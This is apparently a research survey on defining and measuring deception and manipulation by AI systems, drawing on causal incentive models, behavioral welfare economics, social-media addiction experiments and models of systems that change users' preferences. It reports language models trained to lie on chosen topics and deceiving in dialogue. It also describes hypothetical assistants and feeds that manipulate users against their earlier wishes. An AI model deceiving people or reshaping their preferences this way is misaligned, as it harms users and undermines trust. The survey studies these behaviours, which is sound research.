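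The test can also give misleading results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognized the recipe until the user named it, or that the name may have shifted the model from being helpful to avoiding harm. In either case, the edit did more than guarantee an outcome. These are single demonstrations, and the researchers themselves judged whether an answer had meaningfully changed.

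The 2023 work also included language models. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes an experiment in which Ward and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer truthfully except on one topic, such as fruit. Larger models answered reworded questions more consistently and were better at confining their falsehoods to the chosen topic.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against inferring too much from deceptive-looking outputs. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and conceal the trade, but the benefit of concealment plays no part in that choice. He proposes comparing a model's inclination to deny a trade it made with its inclination to confess to one it didn't make.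 If it is more inclined to deny, the benefit of misleading probably contributes to its preference. In tests on two families of open-weight models, he found deceptive-looking behavior without the supposed deceptive mechanism, but also evidence that what the recipient knows can change whether a model prefers to mislead.

He adds that a goal written into the prompt does not show that the model came up with the deception. Ward and colleagues' test does not depend on where a goal came from, so an intention produced by the "banana" instruction counts like any other.

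Other researchers measure a model's beliefs by asking it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) takes a model's belief to be what it consistently answers when nothing pressures it to lie, and compares this with what it says under pressure. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) had two models rate the truth of their own earlier answers outside the original conversation. The average belief was 0.16 to 0.56 for answers flagged as deceptive and 0.77 to 0.81 for the rest. This suggests that many of the flagged answers were not honest mistakes, though the ratings don't show why the models gave them.

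### Leaving intention out

*AI Deception* (2025) drops intention and defines deception by its effects, as signals that systematically induce false beliefs and so lead the receiver to act in the signaler's favor. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, go further and measure only how far a conversation moves the listener from the truth:

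$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert \phi-b_0\rVert_1\Big)$$

Here φ records whether each statement about the world is true (1) or false (0), and *b*<sub>0</sub> and *b<sub>n</sub>* are the listener's probabilities before and after the speaker's *n* utterances. If a house has no garage and two remarks by the seller raise the buyer's probability that it has one from 0.5 to 0.9, the score is 0.2.

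The researchers had language models play both sides of four kinds of dialogue, including house sales and nutrition advice. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deception. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with this measure, and at 0.58 to 0.74 with four others. Models deceived in about 26% of turns without being told to. A small Llama model trained with the measure as a penalty scored 0.11 on it in the house-sale task, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. The average task reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40, though the paper reports no significant loss in performance.

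Abdulhai and colleagues' measure misses the weak defender's bluff if the attacker updates correctly. He thinks the defender is strong with probability 0.9 both before and after the move, so the score is zero. The bluff works by keeping him from learning that the defender is weak, and detecting that requires a comparison with what an honest defender would have revealed. The measure also can't distinguish a lie from a sincere mistake, though that may not matter much to a company trying to keep customers from being misled.

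### Manipulation without a false belief

None of these definitions covers a viewer who keeps watching a series because of the hours she has already spent on it. She may know exactly how many episodes she has watched and how good the next one will be. Ward and colleagues' paper on intention comes closest to her case. Its example is a feed that can show comedy, drama or addictive content to a user who likes either comedy or drama. The user watches anything that matches their taste and anything addictive. Serving either kind of content keeps the user watching every time, and the feed intends this under both policies, so neither its reward nor its intention distinguishes them.

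They also describe a hypothetical user whom addictive content doesn't tempt. With her, the first policy still works every time and the second never does. They use her only to illustrate a change to a causal model, but the comparison with her could supply the missing condition. A system would manipulate someone if it intentionally caused her decision, she would have decided otherwise without a specified weakness, and the system would have acted differently towards a person who lacked that weakness. The last condition excludes a system that merely happens to deal with someone who has the weakness. The addictive feed meets all three conditions, as does a feed that exploits sunk costs. The mathematics tutor fails the second, because its student would still learn from hard exercises if she had no biases. The military bluff also fails the second, so this definition would supplement the definition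 of deception, not replace it.

Nobody appears to have published such a definition for causal games. Hammond and colleagues mention earlier work that treats manipulation as a pattern of strategic reasoning, and argue that their games can express the causal models behind it. Adding the untempted user would also lose the main advantage of the incentive-based approach, which is that nobody has to decide which of a person's responses are mistakes.

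## Behavioral welfare economics as a standard for a person's interests

To show that a system exploited a person's weakness, an analyst has to know what the person would have chosen without that weakness. This is hard when someone chooses one thing in one setting and the opposite in another, because both choices are their own. Behavioral welfare economics tries to work out what is good for people whose choices conflict in this way. Any claim that influence went against a person's interests needs some account of what is good for that person.

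### Choosing both ways

Standard welfare economics infers people's interests from their choices. If someone picks *x* when she could have had *y*, it infers that *x* is better for her. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, extend this approach to people whose choices depend on how the options are presented. They describe a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of options and *d* is the ancillary condition, which other economists call a frame. A frame is any feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that an outside planner would not treat as part of the options, such as a default, the order of a list or the time of the decision. A car's color is part of the option because it stays the same whoever picks the car, while the layout of the order form is a frame because it stops mattering if someone else makes the decision.

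Let *C(X, d)* be the options that she is willing to choose in a situation, and let 𝒢 be the welfare-relevant domain, the set of situations whose choices the analyst agrees to count. Then *x* is unambiguously chosen over *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available:

$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y\notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d)\in\mathcal{G} \text{ with } x,y\in X$$

Bernheim and Rangel prove that *P*\* has no cycles, however erratic her choices are, so every finite set contains at least one option that no other option in the set is ranked above. *P*\* also never ranks an available alternative above the option she chose, provided the analyst has agreed to count that choice. Of all the relations with this property, *P*\* ranks the most pairs of options.

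Suppose a woman pays $10 a month for a streaming service. On a plain screen with equally prominent "keep" and "cancel" buttons, she cancels. On a second screen, the button for keeping her benefits is bright, while canceling takes a small grey link and four more pages, and she keeps the subscription. If both screens count, *P*\* ranks neither option above the other, so by this standard the company did her no harm by showing her the second screen. If the analyst excludes the second screen, canceling is unambiguously better and the screen cost her money. The company could instead argue for excluding the plain screen, perhaps because it didn't remind her of a series she was halfway through, and then keeping the subscription would be unambiguously better.

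The disagreement need not extend to every price. Suppose she would keep the service for up to $6 a month on the plain screen and up to $14 on the other. Keeping it is then unambiguously better below $6, and canceling is unambiguously better above $14. Between those prices, *P*\* does not rank the two options. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their results approach those of ordinary welfare economics as such inconsistencies shrink.

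But the inconsistencies may be large when a system controls the display. Suppose a system could get her to choose either of any two options by changing how the screen is arranged. If every screen counted, *P*\* would rank nothing, so none of the choices the system induced could count as a loss. The stronger the system's influence, the fewer choices can count as losses under this standard, unless the analyst excludes some of the situations that the system created.

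### Ruling out a screen

Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may need to exclude some situations, such as those that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker". A definition of manipulation that relied on this exclusion would be circular. The analyst needs to know the woman's interests to judge whether the screen manipulated her, but would have to make that judgment first to find out her interests.

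More specifically, they propose excluding a situation if the person misperceived her options, for instance because she didn't notice one, forgot a relevant fact or wrongly forecast the consequences. Evidence of misperception can come from outside her choices. For example, if someone chose differently after reading part of the information in a dark room, we would discount that choice. They define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that the person's choices in other situations contradict. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right.

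For the subscription, eye tracking might show that the woman never saw the grey link, or a quiz might show that she thought canceling would delete her account on another service. Either finding would justify excluding the second screen without a judgment about whether she should subscribe. But suppose the screen instead shows her the staff who depend on subscribers, and she keeps paying out of guilt. She understands her options perfectly, so the criterion gives no reason to exclude the screen, though many people would still call it manipulative.

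Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking her which screen she would like to decide on only adds another choice situation, with its own frame. Adding it to the domain can never make *P*\* rank more pairs. To settle the conflict, the analyst would have to let her choice between screens override the choices she made on them, and that would need a further judgment to justify it.

### People whom the frame does not move

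*P*\* also requires knowing what the same person would do on each screen, and a company's records usually show each customer on only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what an analyst can learn from such records. In their invented example, a firm asks to use customers' data for advertising, and 40% agree under an opt-in policy, compared with 65% under an opt-out policy, in which the firm uses the data unless the customer objects.

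Their method rests on four assumptions:

- A person's preference doesn't depend on the frame.
- Which frame she faces is unrelated to how she would choose.
- People who would choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
- The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

Given these, anyone who goes against the default must be a consistent chooser. The 40% who agree under opt-in would agree under either policy, and the 35% who refuse under opt-out would refuse under either. So 75% of customers are consistent, and the share of them who prefer to agree is

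$$\frac{Y_0}{Y_0+1-Y_1}=\frac{0.40}{0.40+0.35}\approx 53\%$$

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> and *Y*<sub>1</sub> are the shares who agree under opt-in and opt-out. The analyst never needs to know which policy any particular customer would have resisted.

A claim of manipulation concerns the other 25%, whom the default moved. The four assumptions alone are not enough to tell what these people prefer, so the share of all customers who prefer to agree could be anywhere from 40% to 65%. One way to learn more is to make people less sensitive to the frame without changing what they want, for example by simplifying the privacy controls. In another invented example, better conditions for deciding raise agreement under opt-in to 45% and lower it under opt-out to 50%, so 95% of customers now choose consistently. Of the 20 in every 100 who have stopped following the default, 5 agree and 15 refuse. The old opt-out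 policy had therefore signed up at least 15 people in 100 who preferred to refuse. The original consistent choosers, 53% of whom prefer to agree, would have been a poor guide to what these 20 prefer.

Goldin and Reck apply the method to an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan by default. Participation rose from 49.1% to 85.9%. About 63% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enroll. For employees whose choice the default changed, the estimate depends on why it changed. If they want the same things as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay, about 71% prefer to enroll. If they followed the default because the decision mattered little to them, the figure is about 56%. Goldin and Reck conclude that a majority of employees probably want the pension, so a default that exploited inertia may have served most of the people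 whose choice it changed.

The method fails if a bias distorts choices in the same way under every frame the analyst observes. If every version of a video app tempts people to stay longer than they intended, their choices will look consistent, and the analyst will conclude that they wanted to stay. Measuring this kind of error requires an experiment that gives people a way to resist the bias.

### Measuring self-control errors

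*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports such an experiment, run in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The economists model self-control problems as a gap between what someone plans and what she does. Ahead of time, she values *x* hours of use at *u(x)*. When the time comes, she chooses as if the value were

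$$u(x)+\gamma x$$

where γ ≥ 0 is the temptation. A person with γ = 0 carries out her plans. Use can also be habit-forming, so that an extra hour today makes her want more tomorrow.

They randomly offered a quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. These participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that, which is evidence of habit formation.

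Separately, they gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and most users could not override a limit immediately. Nobody was paid to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using the limits into the final weeks. Average use in the group given the tool fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks. Participants were only partly aware of the problem, since those without the tool underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day.

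Assuming the limits removed all temptation, which the economists consider conservative, temptation adds 22 minutes of use a day before accounting for habits. Habits add to this because each extra hour raises later demand. Their full model attributes 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use, to self-control problems. The estimate depends on the form of the model, and the participants were volunteers during the first months of the pandemic. The surveys also guided people to set limits that matched their stated ideals, which probably increased the effect.

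The 31% is an error only if the plan is the right standard. Bernheim and Rangel discuss this conflict but decline to settle it. One could argue that the earlier choice is wiser because temptation has not yet taken hold, or that people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. Participants chose both the limits and the $4.20 in advance, so these also reflect what people want ahead of time and can't decide between the two views.

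Other evidence from the experiment depends less on the plan. Participants could permanently switch off the limits, including after being blocked, and only about 4% did. Both treatments reduced reports of losing sleep or using the phone for longer than intended. The payments also raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, though neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. This suggests that people were right to want to use their phones less, but the benefits were modest.

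### Different preferences, same behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behavior alone cannot separate preferences from errors applies to the subscription too. They describe a person by two things, a reward *R*, which is what she wants, and a planner *p*, which is how she turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behavior *p(R)*. The woman who cancels on the plain screen and keeps her subscription on the other fits all of these descriptions:

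| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To cancel | Well, except on the second screen |
| To keep the subscription | Well, except on the plain screen |
| To cancel on the plain screen and keep on the other | Perfectly |
| The reverse of that | By always picking the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed rule that happens to produce these choices |

More data will not help, because each description can be extended to fit whatever she does on any other screen. Asking her won't settle the matter either, because her answer is also behavior, and someone who always picked the worst option would give a misleading answer.

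Armstrong and Mindermann explain why preferring the simplest theory doesn't help. The theory that she perfectly pursues whatever she happens to do is only a line or so longer than a description of her behavior. The sensible theory can't be much shorter, because it must also contain enough information to work out her behavior. It is probably longer, since it also specifies which of her choices are errors.

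The result shows that such judgments need some assumption that cannot come from behavior, though it doesn't make them arbitrary. Goldin and Reck assume that consistent people choose what they prefer, which excludes the customer who always picks the worst option. Allcott and colleagues count what a person plans to do, not what she does when she lapses. The relation *P*\* avoids the problem only while the analyst counts every choice, because it implies nothing about what the customer really wants. Excluding her choice on the second screen as a mistake again requires such an assumption.

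### The inner rational agent

The theorem leaves open the possibility that people have definite preferences that are hard to discover. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) question this possibility. They use "preference purification" to mean treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and reconstructing what people would have chosen had they reasoned correctly. They argue that this practice assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that this picture of human beings is psychologically and philosophically problematic.

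Suppose the woman had unlimited attention and time and a perfect memory. She would know exactly what the service costs and what it offers. But she might still feel more attached to it after seeing a picture from her favorite series, and knowing all the facts doesn't determine how attached she should feel. If she has no preference left once the analyst removes every influence of the screen, the second screen can't have distorted one.

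Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* offers a way around this objection by defining welfare directly by choice, without any assumption about the objectives behind it. The analyst can observe that a person always picks one option over another without positing an inner agent. When her choices conflict, the analyst can accept that her interests are partly undetermined. This is a good defense of *P*\*, but it concedes the point about the disputed screen, where *P*\* gives no ranking. Excluding that screen for lack of information is also easier to defend than fully reconstructing her preferences, because it requires only the claim that she misunderstood her options.

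Goldin and Reck's first assumption, by contrast, gives everyone a preference that doesn't depend on the frame, including people whose choices change with it. They note that someone who thinks such people have no preference that matters can use only the result for consistent choosers. In the advertising example, that person would report that 53% of consistent customers prefer to agree, without judging whether the default wronged the rest.

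One can also understand purification as making a person's attitudes consistent, without assuming that a consistent set was already hidden inside her. This view does not need an inner agent, but there may be more than one way to make her consistent. She could always cancel the subscription or always keep it, and consistency alone does not favor either.

### Addictive features and engaging ones

Kleinberg and colleagues, who model a viewer as having an impulsive and a considered self, judge a feed by the considered self's preferences. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, apply a similar standard to design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. They call a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. They call it merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more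 use in the future.

Viewing time cannot show whether a feature makes an app more enjoyable or only more tempting, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model also implied, but the limits that users set can. Suppose a user plans to spend 60 minutes a day on an app and does so. One new feature makes the videos more enjoyable, so she now plans 80 minutes and spends 80. Another feature raises only the temptation, so she still plans 60 but spends 80. If the platform let her set a limit for the next day, she would choose 60 minutes with the second feature but have no reason to go below 80 with the first. If she were unaware of the temptation, she wouldn't set a limit, but she would wrongly predict that she would spend 60 minutes. A platform could therefore test a feature by giving it to a random group of users and comparing their limits and predictions with other users'.

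The 2020 experiment did not do this. It varied payments and limits while everyone kept the same apps, so we cannot tell how much of the 48 minutes came from the platforms' algorithms and how much from the temptation that any phone offers. The economists call for research that distinguishes addictive features from engaging ones, which courts and legislators already need. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. New York's SAFE for Kids Act bars platforms from giving users under 18 algorithmic feeds without parental consent.

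A product may leave people better off even if one of its features fails this test. The economists estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the yearly benefit from individual platforms run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. The errors also vary widely between people. In the economists' model, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so an audit based on the average user would understate the harm to some people and overstate it for others.

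The test compares what users do with what they would choose in advance. It is hardest to apply to teenagers, who are the subject of the most heated political debate. Allcott and colleagues point out that many adolescents may not yet know how much time they want to spend on social media in the long run.

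## Which preferences should judge influence when the influence changes them

The subscriber who canceled on one screen and kept her service on another made conflicting choices, but she could go back and cancel again. Influence that changes what a person wants is harder to judge, because afterwards the person no longer wants to undo the change. Suppose a woman with health problems tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. In training, the assistant learned that people are more satisfied when it soothes their worries about their health than when it urges them to eat well. It soothes her worries, and in time she is eating fast food regularly without guilt. She now approves of what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified by it when she gave the instruction.

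Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a similar example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask which of her judgments a system should serve.

### A reward function for each state of mind

An ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function. The dynamic-reward version (DR-MDP) adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything in her mind that affects how she rates the system's actions. Each θ has its own reward function *R<sub>θ</sub>*, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. Carroll and colleagues include moods and beliefs in θ along with preferences because existing methods for learning rewards from people cannot reliably separate the three.

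The main example is a feed used by a man who despises conspiracy theories. At each step, the feed either pushes conspiracy content, which makes him a believer, or does nothing, which returns him to his original views. In his original state, he rates a push at −100 and doing nothing at 10. As a believer, he rates a push at 100 and doing nothing at −100. He also has preferences about what the feed should do in the other state. With his original views, he wants it never to push, even if he has become a believer. As a believer, he wants it always to push, even if he has stopped believing.

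The totals over ten steps depend on whose ratings count.

| Whose ratings count | Feed does nothing | Feed always pushes |
|---|---|---|
| The original man's, throughout | 100 | −1,000 |
| The believer's, throughout | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| His own at each step | 100 | 800 |

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function that the person could come to have. This one is, since the first two rows favor opposite policies. The third row adds up what he feels at the time. The first push costs 100 and each later one gains 100, so pushing for *H* steps brings 100*H* − 200, while doing nothing brings 10*H*. Pushing therefore wins whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. (Some of the paper's appendix tables have it winning sooner, which these numbers contradict.)

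The model measures influence against an inaction policy, π<sub>noop</sub>, under which the system never acts. A policy π influences the person if

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. This definition is broader than the instrumental control incentive in causal diagrams because it includes side effects. For example, a system rewarded only for acting at random, whose random actions happened to change its user, would have an incentive for influence under this definition but not under the causal one. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because side effects can also do harm, as in Farquhar and colleagues' news simulation.

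### Eight objectives

A designer training a system in this setting must decide whose ratings count at each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, and two more of their cases help show how these answers differ.

In the first, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet he would hate it and rate each further step at −10.

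The second is clickbait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader rates a clickbait story at 7 and a news story at 5. After one clickbait story she stops trusting the site, and from then on she rates news at 2 and clickbait at 0. News is also the inaction policy here, since a site that ranked stories by votes might show it anyway.

| Objective | Conspiracy feed | Would-be poet | News site |
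|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Pushes | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Pushes | Pushes until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Pushes | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Leaves him alone | Pushes | Clickbait |
| Constrained | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Pushes | Clickbait |
| Privileged (original self) | Leaves him alone | Pushes | Clickbait |
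| Unambiguously desirable | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

**Real-time reward** adds up the person's ratings as she gives them, on the reasoning that whoever lives through a moment should judge it. Recommenders that learn to maximize long-run clicks do roughly this, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. As the conspiracy feed shows, such a system can get more reward by changing her. This can happen even when she would object both before and after the change. In another of the paper's examples, the original person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed person rates them at 25 and 20, so both prefer inaction. But over ten steps, nine rounds of influence followed by one of inaction total 185 points, while inaction throughout totals 50, because the changed person rates both options higher.

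That sum assumes that a person's ratings in different states of mind are on the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. A defender of real-time reward might say that the original man's −100 is too mild, and that he should have objected more strongly if his conversion was going to last. Carroll and colleagues reply that the believer could then raise his ratings too, and the two would keep answering each other with more extreme ratings.

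**Final reward** uses the person's ratings at the end, since people often judge better in hindsight. Training a language model on ratings that people give after reading its whole answer is similar. This approach ignores the man's original objections, and the feed should push even if it has only one step, because the believer it creates will rate that push at 100. Later judgments are not always better, even when nobody is trying to change them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that some people used fewer of the available facts when they made moral choices in later sessions. A system should arguably ignore this change if they had stopped thinking everything through, but should follow their later choices if they had worked out what mattered to them.

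**Initial reward** uses the person's initial ratings and ignores later changes in them, but it can still reward influence. If the man is already a believer when the company measures his preferences, the feed will keep him one, and will push him back if he drifts away. Measuring again doesn't help, because he will say that he likes things as they are. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and give the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought because its client endorsed them at the start. For the poet, the objective favors change instead, because the best way to satisfy his original ambition is to turn him into someone who hates his life.

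**Natural-shift reward** instead weights the ratings by how likely the person would be to hold them at each step without the system. This allows for people who change on their own, and it resembles the penalty that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested with random recommendations. But without the system, the would-be poet would have kept his ambition and the reader her trust, so the system still pushes him and shows her clickbait. The reward also gives the system no incentive to help people become better than they would have been without it.

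**Constrained real-time reward** rules out influence directly. The system maximizes real-time reward using only policies under which the person's mind develops exactly as it would have without the system. In most of the paper's examples, this leaves inaction as the only policy, and the mathematics tutor could again hardly teach.

**Myopic reward** counts only the current step, so the system gains nothing by changing later ratings. The system leaves the original man alone, but it still pushes conspiracy content to anyone who already believes it and shows clickbait to a trusting reader. *MONA* has the same problem.

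A designer may also be wrong about whether a system is myopic. Suppose a video site always picks the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session and regularly updates its predictions with new data. Each choice looks like a one-step decision, but the predictions already account for what the site will show next, so updating them and then picking videos based on them improves the long-run policy each time. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find.

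**Privileged reward** treats one set of ratings as correct and uses it throughout. These ratings might reflect what the person would want if she were better informed or free of cognitive biases, much like the benchmarks in error-based models of manipulation. This works well if the designer chooses well, but the model doesn't specify how to choose. Even a reasonable choice can backfire. For example, if the designer privileges the poet's ambition, the system will make him a poet.

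Carroll and colleagues propose the remaining objective themselves. A policy is **unambiguously desirable** if every reward function that the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\quad\text{for all }\theta$$

Among these policies, the system chooses one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy in the group is better by one set of ratings and at least as good by all the rest. This never requires comparing ratings across states of mind, and it allows some influence. One example in the paper is a person who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would think that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

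This objective often permits nothing except inaction. In the conspiracy example, inaction is the original man's favorite policy, so he would veto any other. The objective also gives people a veto in states of mind that nobody would trust. Suppose a tutor could teach so badly that a student came to hate mathematics and rated any lesson below no lesson. The objective would then forbid teaching her well too, because the version of her that hates mathematics would object.

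### How far ahead the system looks

Researchers have disagreed about whether a shorter horizon makes a system safer. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of horizon length. Two of them are that a longer horizon gives a system more ways to influence people, since a five-step plan can't produce its reward within three steps, and more time to make up the reward it loses by influencing them. For example, the conspiracy feed can convert the man in one step, but doing so produces a net gain only from the third step on.

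They prove a general version of the second effect for DR-MDPs with a finite number of states, no randomness, and two cognitive states, where the person can move from the first to the second but not back. If some policy gets more long-run reward per step from the changed person than any policy could get from the unchanged one, then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence once the horizon is long enough. This is because the reward lost by changing her is fixed, while the gain accumulates. If changing her loses 1,000 points and then adds 0.1 per step, the system breaks even after 10,000 steps. The theorem applies to undiscounted sums of reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 0.1 per step is worth at most 10 points in total, so the system would never recover the 1,000.

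The third effect favors long horizons because they take delayed losses into account. A site that plans one step ahead shows the trusting reader clickbait, which earns 7 points, instead of news, which earns 5. A site that plans two steps ahead starts with news, because news followed by clickbait earns 12 points and clickbait followed by news earns 9. If it makes a new two-step plan at every step, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it. Over ten steps it earns 50 points, while the site that plans one step ahead earns at most 25.

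These effects can combine so that influence is the better policy only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, until the reward per step falls below zero. Influence earns more in total than doing nothing at horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and less at all others.

### The same numbers can describe a welcome change

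Carroll and colleagues also describe a tired woman lying on the couch, scrolling through her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and doing nothing at 10. A nudge gets her moving, and once she feels energetic, she rates nudges at 100 and doing nothing at −100. She would then want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

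These numbers are the same as the conspiracy feed's. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge her and that the feed should leave the man alone, but any rule that looks only at the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike. One could object that full information about the two people would give different numbers. Carroll and colleagues answer that a system learns its numbers from what people say and do, so it could plausibly learn the same ones in both cases. A designer could write a separate rule for each example, but a social media feed affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once, and one objective has to cover them all.

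A designer who treats θ as part of the ordinary state still has to choose one of these objectives. The paper proves that, by keeping the whole history in the state, an ordinary Markov decision process can express whichever objective the designer chooses. This may make the problem easier to compute.

Modeling beliefs separately from preferences might help more. Carroll and colleagues mention rating every outcome as the person would under correct beliefs. If the man values conspiracy content only because he believes false things, his enthusiasm would no longer count, while the woman's enthusiasm for exercise rests on no such error. But this approach again requires a model of people's mistakes, and it does not address changes of taste that involve no false belief.

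### Preferences about preferences

The man and the woman may also differ in what they want to want. She may wish she were someone who exercised, while he has no wish to become a believer. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin argue that a recommender must learn such meta-preferences, because causal analysis alone cannot tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones. A guilty pleasure, for instance, is something a person likes but wishes she didn't. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recommender that kept his tastes fixed would frustrate that wish.

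People also care about how their preferences change. A person may be glad to acquire a taste by reading and trying things, yet object to acquiring it through subliminal messages. Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict how an item would change someone, it should ask her before showing it, much as viewers are warned about a film's content by its rating. It could also show her what it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her say whether that is one of her tastes.

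They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they concede that a recommender could change the meta-preferences too. The woman whose assistant soothed away her health worries has probably lost her wish to eat better along with the habit, so asking her now would not reveal the problem. The question of which ratings count then applies to meta-preferences as well.

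Asking beforehand avoids this but gives the earlier self the final say, and people can be wrong about what they will come to value. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) also notes that a weak meta-preference (a preference about one's own preferences) should not automatically override a strongly held ordinary one. The DR-MDP cannot explicitly represent any of this, because its reward functions rate the system's actions but not changes in the person's state of mind. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding such ratings.

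### Approval before and after

Policymakers have faced a similar problem with "nudges", which steer people's choices by changing how the options are presented. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses L. A. Paul and Sunstein's objection that when a nudge changes someone's values, she may approve of it afterwards only because it changed them. The believer's case would pass Thaler and Sunstein's test for this reason.

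As Carroll and colleagues describe it, Pettigrew's alternative requires people to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends this idea to policies with many steps. Unlike unambiguous desirability, Pettigrew's account has a person judge by a weighted average of her current values and her values at other times, so she can approve of a nudge that she currently dislikes.

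Applied to the trainer, this can explain why the two cases differ. If the tired woman gives weight *w* to her energetic self, she approves of the nudge when

$$-100(1-w)+100w\ >\ 10(1-w)-100w$$

which holds when *w* is above about 35%. The man could give his believing self a weight near zero and so reject the push, even though his other numbers are the same as hers. The weights carry the information that the original model lacked.

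The calculation again assumes that ratings from different states are on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues raise two further difficulties. People who revise their weights at each decision may start plans and then abandon them. It is also unclear how to separate the weights from the ratings. The man's −100 may already reflect how little he would value being a happy believer, and applying the weights would then count this low value twice.

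### Models since 2024

Some recent theory lets preferences change, but not in response to the system. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that repeatedly works with a person whose preferences it cannot see. The preferences may differ from round to round, but the model fixes their sequence before the first round. In DR-MDP terms, no policy influences preferences any more than inaction does, so maximizing real-time reward creates no incentive to change them. Such results cannot show how an assistant would behave if it could affect what people want.

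*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the concern from individuals to societies, whose values shift across generations and when circumstances change abruptly. It points out that a personalized assistant still treats preferences as fixed if it takes its current estimate of a user's preferences as the target.

*Constructive Alignment* argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets their agreement by shaping what they want. Its budget for preference shifts is in effect a looser version of the constrained objective. The budget would let a tutor teach to some extent, but it would treat the trainer and the conspiracy feed alike if both shifted people's preferences by the same amount.

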